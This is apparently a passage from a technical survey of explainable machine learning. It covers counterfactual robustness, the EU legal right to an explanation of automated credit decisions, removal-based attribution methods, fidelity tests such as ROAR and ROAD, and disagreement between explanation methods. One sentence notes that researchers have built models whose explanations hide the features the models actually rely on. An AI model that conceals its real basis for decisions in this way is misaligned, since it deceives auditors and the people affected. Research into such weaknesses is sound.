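| Method | Cancer: survival | Cancer: distance | Credit: survival | Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
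| Nearest real example | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, median threshold | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

On the credit data, RobX kept the counterfactuals valid when the model was updated, but it more than doubled the change required of applicants. The stricter threshold required a further 43% increase without improving validity. A larger change also doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will stay valid. Using the nearest real example with the desired outcome as the counterfactual required almost as large a change as RobX, but 17% of those counterfactuals became invalid.

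On the credit data, APΔS beat Wachter and colleagues' method on both measures. It tests candidate counterfactuals against small random changes to the network's parameters, so it needs access to the model's internals. On the cancer data, its counterfactuals remained valid under 94% of such changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. Its formal guarantee covers only the small random changes.

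BetaRCE, from *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), lets the user specify which kinds of retraining to expect and how often a counterfactual must survive them. The benchmark used 32 extra models and required 95% confidence that a counterfactual would survive at least 90% of retrainings. With a uniform prior, the counterfactual must get the intended outcome from all 32 models, which puts the lower bound on its survival rate at 91%. A single failure would reduce that bound to about 86%. A lender can train these extra models, but an outsider who can only query the lender's system cannot.

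Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't test whether anyone could make the proposed changes. A distance in MADs may be a poor guide to the effort required, since a typical difference in income between two people may take one of them years to close.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly because they thought the law required too little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions explaining a particular decision only in a non-binding recital. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that no binding right to an explanation existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes six years of academic debate over that question.

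On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the right to an explanation exists. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, although it had rated her as not creditworthy in its profiling.

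The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

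The Court came close to describing a counterfactual when it remarked that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a variation in their data "would have led to a different result". The Court thus allowed counterfactuals, but it did not require them or hold that one is always enough. For the applicant who has only an income, even both counterfactuals together mention only savings and a guarantor. They do not reveal that the lender used income, so it seems safer for a lender to list the data it used as well.

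Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the new right's practical effect.

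Article 86 has formally applied since the general date of application, 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is uncertain because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender might argue that the article doesn't yet cover any system. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could let a private lender keep an old scoring system and never owe an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

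The third right is in the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), its Article 18(8) covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on such processing. Consumers can ask for human intervention, a review, and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

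### What the law leaves open

The Court's phrase "actually applied" in effect requires attribution fidelity, so an explanation that contradicts the real procedure is inadequate. But neither the judgment nor the two statutory rights set a test for fidelity or an acceptable level of error. They don't settle whether a lender could rely on LIME's surrogate for the loan rule, which has an R² of 0.73, or which reference distribution a lender should use for SHAP.

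*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matches the properties of explanation methods to the Act's provisions and ranks the methods by their potential for compliance.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls technical explanations of credit scores a "regulatory fiction" because they can satisfy transparency rules on paper without any real effect. It argues that only "justifiable AI" can fulfil the legal promise to consumers. Part of this criticism applies to counterfactuals. "With savings, you would have been approved" is easy to understand and check, but it does not explain why savings should matter.

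The legal requirements for stability are even weaker. None of the three rights expressly requires a lender to give the same explanation twice, or to give similar explanations to similar applicants. Nor does any of them require a counterfactual to remain valid after the model is retrained. The Court's remark concerns what the original model would have decided, which does not change when the lender replaces that model. The Court also described the main purpose of the GDPR right as letting people express their view and contest the decision, rather than helping them succeed next time. An applicant who spends a year saving because of a counterfactual therefore bears the risk that the model will change. A lender could remove that risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, without requiring a larger change from the applicant.

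## RISE and the removal tests: hiding parts of the input

Occlusion is an early method for explaining image classifiers. It hides one part of the input at a time, for example by sliding a grey square across a photograph, and scores each part by how much the output falls. The list of changes is fixed, whereas a counterfactual search keeps changing the input until the decision flips.

For the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, we can hide a fact by setting it to "no". The loan rule refuses the applicant if we hide income, but still approves them if we hide only savings or only the guarantor. Occlusion therefore gives income a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. These scores are correct, but a reader would probably conclude that income was enough, when the rule refuses anyone who has only an income. Occlusion misses that the applicant also needed either savings or a guarantor,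 because it never hides both together.

Hiding every combination of d parts would reveal this, but it takes 2^d queries, while occlusion takes d + 1. RISE and the Sobol method sample the combinations.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplies the image by a random mask M. The mask is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it turns black. The importance of pixel i is the model's average score for the chosen class over the masks that keep that pixel:

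Sᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1],

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. With N sampled masks, the estimate is the sum of f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ divided by N × p, where p is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel.

Hiding each pixel independently would produce speckled images, which can swing a network's output erratically. RISE therefore builds each mask in three steps:

1. It fills a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros at even odds.
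2. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells so that the mask has soft edges.
3. It crops the result at a random offset.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50.

On the loan rule with even odds, the output averages 3/4 over the masks that keep income, 1/2 over those that keep savings, and 1/2 over those that keep the guarantor. A fact that the rule ignores, such as the district, would score 3/8, the average over all masks, so a RISE score means little until we compare it with that average. Income scores 3/8 above the average, and savings and the guarantor each score 1/8 above it. These differences are half the coefficients LIME gave with equal weights. This is true whenever each part is kept or hidden independently with even odds, so the two methods then rank the parts identically.

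### Sobol indices: sharing out the variance

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a tool that physicists and economists use to study complicated models. They let the masks vary at random and measure how much of the resulting variance in the output comes from each part. There are two indices for part i:

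Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Mᵢ]) / Var(f)

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all mask entries except Mᵢ)] / Var(f).

The first-order index S counts what the part does on its own. The total index T also counts every interaction that involves the part.

Over the eight masks of the loan rule, the output has a variance of 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. Income has a first-order index of 0.60 and a total index of 0.80. Savings and the guarantor each have a first-order index of 0.07 and a total index of 0.27. The first-order indices add up to 0.73, which equals the R² of LIME's linear surrogate because both measure the share of variance that the facts explain separately. The total index for savings is four times its first-order index, so the effect of savings depends heavily on the other facts. The indices don't show what kind of dependence this is, since the rules "savings or a guarantor" and "savings and a guarantor" have identical indices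 when each fact is kept with probability 1/2.

To estimate T, the method draws two sets of N masks. For each part i, it replaces that part's entries in the first set with those from the second. It estimates Tᵢ as half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance. This takes N(d + 2) queries in total. Fel and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid (d = 121) and N = 32, so they needed 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries, about half of RISE's 8,000. Their masks dim each region by a varying amount instead of either hiding or keeping it.

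They also measured how quickly each method converges by comparing its ranking of image regions with its ranking after 10,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.73, so RISE maps can still contain substantial sampling noise after thousands of queries.

A variance has no direction, so the indices don't show whether a part is evidence for or against a class. A signed version multiplies each total index by the sign of the part's occlusion score. For our applicant, that sign is zero for savings and the guarantor, so the signed scores are 0.80, 0 and 0, which repeats occlusion's mistake of scoring both parts at zero.

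### One operation, different summaries

These methods are easy to compare using the framework of Covert and colleagues, which describes each method by its choice of removal, output and summary. All the methods below measure the model's prediction. The Sobol method is newer than the framework but fits it. The last column gives the scores for income, savings and the guarantor when every method removes a fact by setting it to "no" and LIME uses equal weights.

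| Method | Usual way of removing | Summary | Scores for the loan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | fall in output when one part goes | 1, 0, 0 |
| RISE | set to zero | average output when the part stays | 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 |
| LIME for images | set to a default value | coefficients of a linear model | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| SHAP | redraw, marginally or conditionally | Shapley value | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
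| Sobol, total index | dim towards a fixed value | share of variance | 0.80, 0.27, 0.27 |

The scores differ only because the summaries differ. Other methods change a different element. PredDiff is occlusion with conditional removal, and LossSHAP applies the Shapley formula to a prediction's error instead of the prediction itself. Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining the three choices. They also argue that conditional removal is the only kind consistent with the axioms of probability, but Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal in SHAP.

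### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

Researchers need some way to decide which explanation of a real network is most faithful, and the usual tests remove features too. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two of the most popular along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of importance that the explanation gives them, records the probability of the class after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. A low area is good, because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. These were the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

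| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE won both tests, but it used 8,000 queries per image and LIME only 1,000.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion" score computed by removing the least important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

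Deletion and insertion check different claims. Suppose an explanation of our applicant's approval ranks income first, then the irrelevant district, then savings and the guarantor. Its deletion score is perfect, because removing income makes the rule refuse the applicant and no later removal changes that. Insertion exposes the error, because restoring income and the district does not bring back the approval, while restoring income and savings does. However, insertion gives the same score whether income or savings comes first, and deletion distinguishes those two orders. Both tests use only the order of the scores, not their size, so every method in the loan table except occlusion gets the same result for the same ordering. Occlusion ties savings and the guarantor at zero, but it also gets that result if it breaks the tie the same way.

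The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues does test the sizes. Its general form is

E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input, so I · φ is the predicted change in output. The tester chooses the distribution of I, which may hide groups of features, move the input towards one or several reference inputs, or add noise.

### Does the score measure the explanation or the odd input?

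All these tests feed the model altered inputs, most of them off-distribution. As with the brain scan, the output may change because of the black patches rather than what they hide. A patch can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may label the image a balloon.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognize the objects, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

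Good behaviour on altered inputs is no guarantee either: researchers have built models whose explanations hide what the models use.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned the retraining experiment into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Explain every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
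3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Removing the pixels that a good explanation marks as useful should leave the new network with low accuracy. The researchers tested 18 methods on three datasets, which required 540 altered versions of the data. Three gradient methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations of noisy copies of the image, did no better than random. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. On a smaller image dataset, CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that a retrained network kept its accuracy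 until 70% of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

However, ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose again that the applicant's district is an exact copy of income in the lender's records. If we remove income from every record and retrain, the new model can use the district to make the same decisions. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR rates income as unimportant, even if the original model used income and ignored the district. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

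The ROAR paper fits a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and then removes features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. The paper takes this as evidence for retraining, but the drop without retraining may fairly describe the original model. The same random signal is added, at different strengths, to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. If it does, it relies on those twelve features even though they carry no information about the label. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which is different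 from what the model used.

### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining can also cause leakage, because the model can learn from which inputs were removed. For example, if an explainer picks income for every approved applicant and savings for every refused one, and removal leaves a blank, a retrained model can recover every decision from the position of the blank alone. Its accuracy stays perfect, so ROAR gives the explanation a bad score no matter how informative the removed values were.

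Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found this on real images in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving direct neighbours twice the weight of diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, one variant of integrated gradients was the worst of four methods when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were removed first. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders was −0.01 with the fixed colour and 0.61 with ROAD's fill. The new fill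 also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Blurring an explanation map can improve its ROAR and ROAD scores, even though blurring adds no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The likely reason is that a blurred map causes the test to remove solid blocks of pixels, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

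This weakens the finding that several methods did no better than random. They were compared with randomly scattered pixels, and a random rectangle would have been much harder to beat. It also casts some doubt on the strong results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image.

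### Rankings change with the fill-in value

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods with 11 kinds of fill, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill that a researcher could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best ranking orders features by that product, as occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients do. Adding random noise to a feature instead changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the best ranking follows the plain gradient. Both kinds of method describe the model correctly, and which one scores better in a removal test depends on the fill.

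Insertion rankings were much steadier across fills, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the test mostly measures how quickly an explanation makes the image resemble the training data again. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

A more realistic fill does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If an explanation correctly marks the snow for removal, an image generator will fill the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The evidence stays, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues instead construct one fill image for each model by searching for an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This removed more information than the standard fills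 and kept images closer to the training data, but it needs access to the network's internals.

### Testing the tests against known answers

To check whether a test works, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) made such explanations in *F-Fidelity* by replacing more and more of a reasonable explanation with random noise. A sound test should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy.

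F-Fidelity first fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts masked, so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, their shape can't leak information, and one fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method. (EVAL-X, a test for learned selectors, uses a similar idea.) F-Fidelity then removes a random portion of the features that the explanation selects, never more than was removed during fine-tuning. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes random portions but doesn't fine-tune the model.

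The table gives the rank correlation between each test's order and the true order on a ResNet when the most important pixels are removed first. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Images and explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
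| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR generally rated noisier versions of the Grad-CAM map above cleaner ones. But when the least important pixels were removed first, all four tests ranked the versions perfectly. On sensor data from a boiler, that order was harder, and the four tests' correlations were 0.22, 0.36, 0.53 and 0.86.

F-Fidelity is clearly the best of the four, but it still tests a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model, and it requires access to training. The known order also covers only noisy versions of one explanation. A test that ranks those correctly might still compare different methods, such as LIME and RISE, unfairly.

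In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Fel and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on one standard dataset, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 87.7% for the Sobol method on VGG16. The boxes show where the object is, which may not be what the model uses. If a network recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation points at the road and counts as a miss.

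### Scoring a removal method by a removal test

An explanation method that works by removing features has an advantage in a test that removes them in the same way. Yeh and colleagues proved this for infidelity. Occlusion gets the best possible score if the tester hides one feature at a time, and Shapley values get it if the tester draws groups of features to hide using the weights from the Shapley formula.

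We can check this on the loan rule, with removal again meaning "no". When the tester hides one fact at a time, occlusion's scores have a perfect infidelity of 0, and SHAP's scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 have an infidelity of 1/18. When the tester hides one or two facts, with all six groups equally likely, occlusion's infidelity is 1/6 and SHAP's is 1/9. SHAP now has the lower infidelity, although the model and both explanations are the same. Sarpong and Commey point out a more extreme case, in which some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that SHAP passes by construction.

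Experiments show the same effect. In the deletion test on ResNet50V2, where lower scores are better, Fel and colleagues found that occlusion scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for removing pixels at random. When they deleted words from film reviews instead, occlusion was the best method. On the language model BERT it scored 0.531, against 0.662 for the Sobol method. They attribute this to the masks, because the Sobol masks removed about half the words at once, while occlusion removed one, much like the first steps of the test. With masks that removed far fewer words, the Sobol method scored 0.527.

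Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go further and train a network to produce explanations that score well on deletion and insertion. On the image network ViT-B/16, after three steps of refinement for each image, it scored 0.122 on deletion and 0.649 on insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.638 for TIS, the strongest earlier method. TIS remained slightly ahead on two measures that the new method was not trained on, which dim the image according to the explanation and check the model's confidence. The new method also did well on ROAD and on a comparison with human outlines of objects, so its gains are not purely an artefact of training on the test. But Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion "proxy measures". They trained on blocks of pixels partly because an explainer trained on single pixels could learn to exploit the network's weaknesses instead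 of finding what it relies on.

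## Do explanations agree across methods, nearby inputs and retrained models?

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model. Researchers can also compare explanations with each other, which doesn't require choosing a fill-in value. They can explain two nearly identical inputs, apply two methods to one prediction, or explain the same prediction made by two equally accurate models. Agreement is weak evidence of fidelity because both explanations can make the same mistake, and disagreement is hard to interpret because different explanations can both be right.

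### Nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure input stability by the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the measure is

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x, 0.1 in their experiments. This is a local Lipschitz constant. A lower value means a more stable explanation, but no particular value is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods. They find the worst x′ with an optimizer that uses earlier results to choose the next input to try. For data made up of categories, where tiny changes make no sense, they take x′ from the test set instead.

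One study applied LIME and SHAP to random forests on standard tabular datasets and to a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it also tested occlusion and several methods that use gradients or other model internals. Tiny changes to the digits significantly changed the explanations from every method, especially LIME. The study also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost invisibly. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed dramatically.

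Overall, LIME and the other methods that only query the model were less stable than the gradient methods. The true difference may be larger, because the optimizer had 40 tries to find the worst case for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods, and a shorter search is less likely to find it.

However, some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to the input may be sampling noise. On the loan rule with 100 random masks, each LIME coefficient has a standard error of 0.05, so two runs on the same applicant typically differ by about 0.12 in total. For two inputs 0.01 apart, this noise alone would give a ratio of explanation change to input change of about 12.

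A less stable explanation method can still be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods, including LIME and SHAP, on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose correct attributions could be worked out. LIME appeared to be the least stable, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the attribution values directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with what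 sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position in both.
- Sign agreement is the share that are in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that match in position and sign.
- Rank correlation compares the two orderings of a chosen set of features.
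- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The measures can give very different results for the same two explanations. Suppose one method ranks the applicant's features as income, savings, guarantor and another as savings, income, guarantor, all with positive signs. For the top two features, feature agreement is a perfect 1 and rank agreement is 0. Over all three features, the rank correlation is 0.5 and the pairwise agreement is 2/3.

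Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS, German credit records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

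On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on when the two explanations disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. About a third of the reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. Matching intuition is a poor test of attribution fidelity, because a faithful explanation of a model that behaves unexpectedly should be counterintuitive.

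Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% for arbitrary rules or no rule therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace much of the disagreement to a difference in the question. They show that eight popular methods all do what LIME does openly, which is to fit a simple model g to the black box f around an input x₀:

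g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random alteration of the input, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. In all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the explanation. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood, which is the set of alterations they consider, and in whether g has to match the output of f or its slope.

| Method | Neighbourhood | g must match |
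|---|---|---|
| LIME | random parts hidden, weighted by closeness | output |
| Kernel SHAP | random parts hidden, with Shapley weights | output |
| Occlusion | one part hidden at a time | output |
| C-LIME | random noise added | output |
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | slope |
| Plain gradients | vanishingly small noise added | slope |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slope |
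| Gradient × input | whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slope |

Even a linear model can get two different explanations, as in Picard and colleagues' proof about fill-in values. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give a feature's weight, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input give the weight times the feature's value when removing a feature means setting it to zero. This fits Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS, where plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

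Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a model g from the simple class G stays close to the black box f throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where g's worst error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any model in G can achieve. The proof finds an input where g has a large error and builds a neighbourhood that contains it.

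For the loan rule, occlusion's attributions of 1 for income and 0 for both savings and the guarantor correspond to the surrogate "approve anyone with an income". For our applicant with all three facts, the surrogate is right whenever we remove at most one fact. If we remove both savings and the guarantor, it predicts 1 but the rule gives 0. A different linear formula could reduce that error only by introducing others, since every linear formula in the three facts is off by at least 1/3 for one of the eight possible applicants.

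The theorem means that no method can be called best until the user specifies a neighbourhood. One method can still be better than another for a given purpose, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. An explanation can also be good everywhere if the black box is simple enough that d(f, G) is zero.

Han and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and the two scaling methods did best. When they added noise to them instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

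### Retrained models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared explanations only where two networks of similar accuracy predicted the same class, and found that the networks could still rely on different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features more than the other two sources of randomness did. On images, the three sources differed less in their effects.

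Changing the type of model can alter explanations more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on cases where all five models made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

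On census data, for example, SHAP attributed the income predictions of XGBoost, a boosted tree model, mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and those of the logistic regression mainly to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore find a warning sign in the logistic regression's explanations but not in XGBoost's, even though the two models made the same predictions.

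Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the controlled experiment, explanations of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. However, XGBoost training is deterministic unless it samples rows or columns, so the different seeds probably produced identical models.

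The main study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the difference may come from the explainers. The gap in correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME was used for both types of model on five of the datasets. Explanations of different neural networks also often disagreed. The correlation was below 0.5 for 34% of network pairs, compared with 47% to 49% of pairs that combined a network with another type of model.

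### When an explanation should change

As the loan rule showed earlier, a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does, so not all of this instability is a defect of the explanations, though some authors treat it that way. The table shows how much the rule's exact SHAP values differ between our applicant and three others who each lack one fact, with a random applicant as the reference.

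| Missing fact | Decision | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Change in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | approve | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 | |
| guarantor | approve | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| savings | approve | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| income | refuse | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Changing one fact moves the input a distance of 1, so the last column gives Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio for each neighbour. Their measure would be the largest of these, 0.92, which comes from the one change that reverses the decision. The smaller changes in the explanation are also justified, because losing either savings or the guarantor makes the other essential.

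*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that a model's smoothness limits how much its explanations can change between nearby inputs. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between nearby inputs, exact SHAP values change by at most 2√d × L per unit, where d is the number of features. The bound is loose, at 20L for 100 features, and someone who can only query the model can't be sure of L.

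Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not, and suggest that the answer depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model should see everything that influenced the output, including unstable background noise. Someone using the model to study the world may want only the stable influences, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think explanations for that purpose may need to be even more stable than the model. That seems reasonable for science, but such an explanation would no longer fully explain why the model gave its output.

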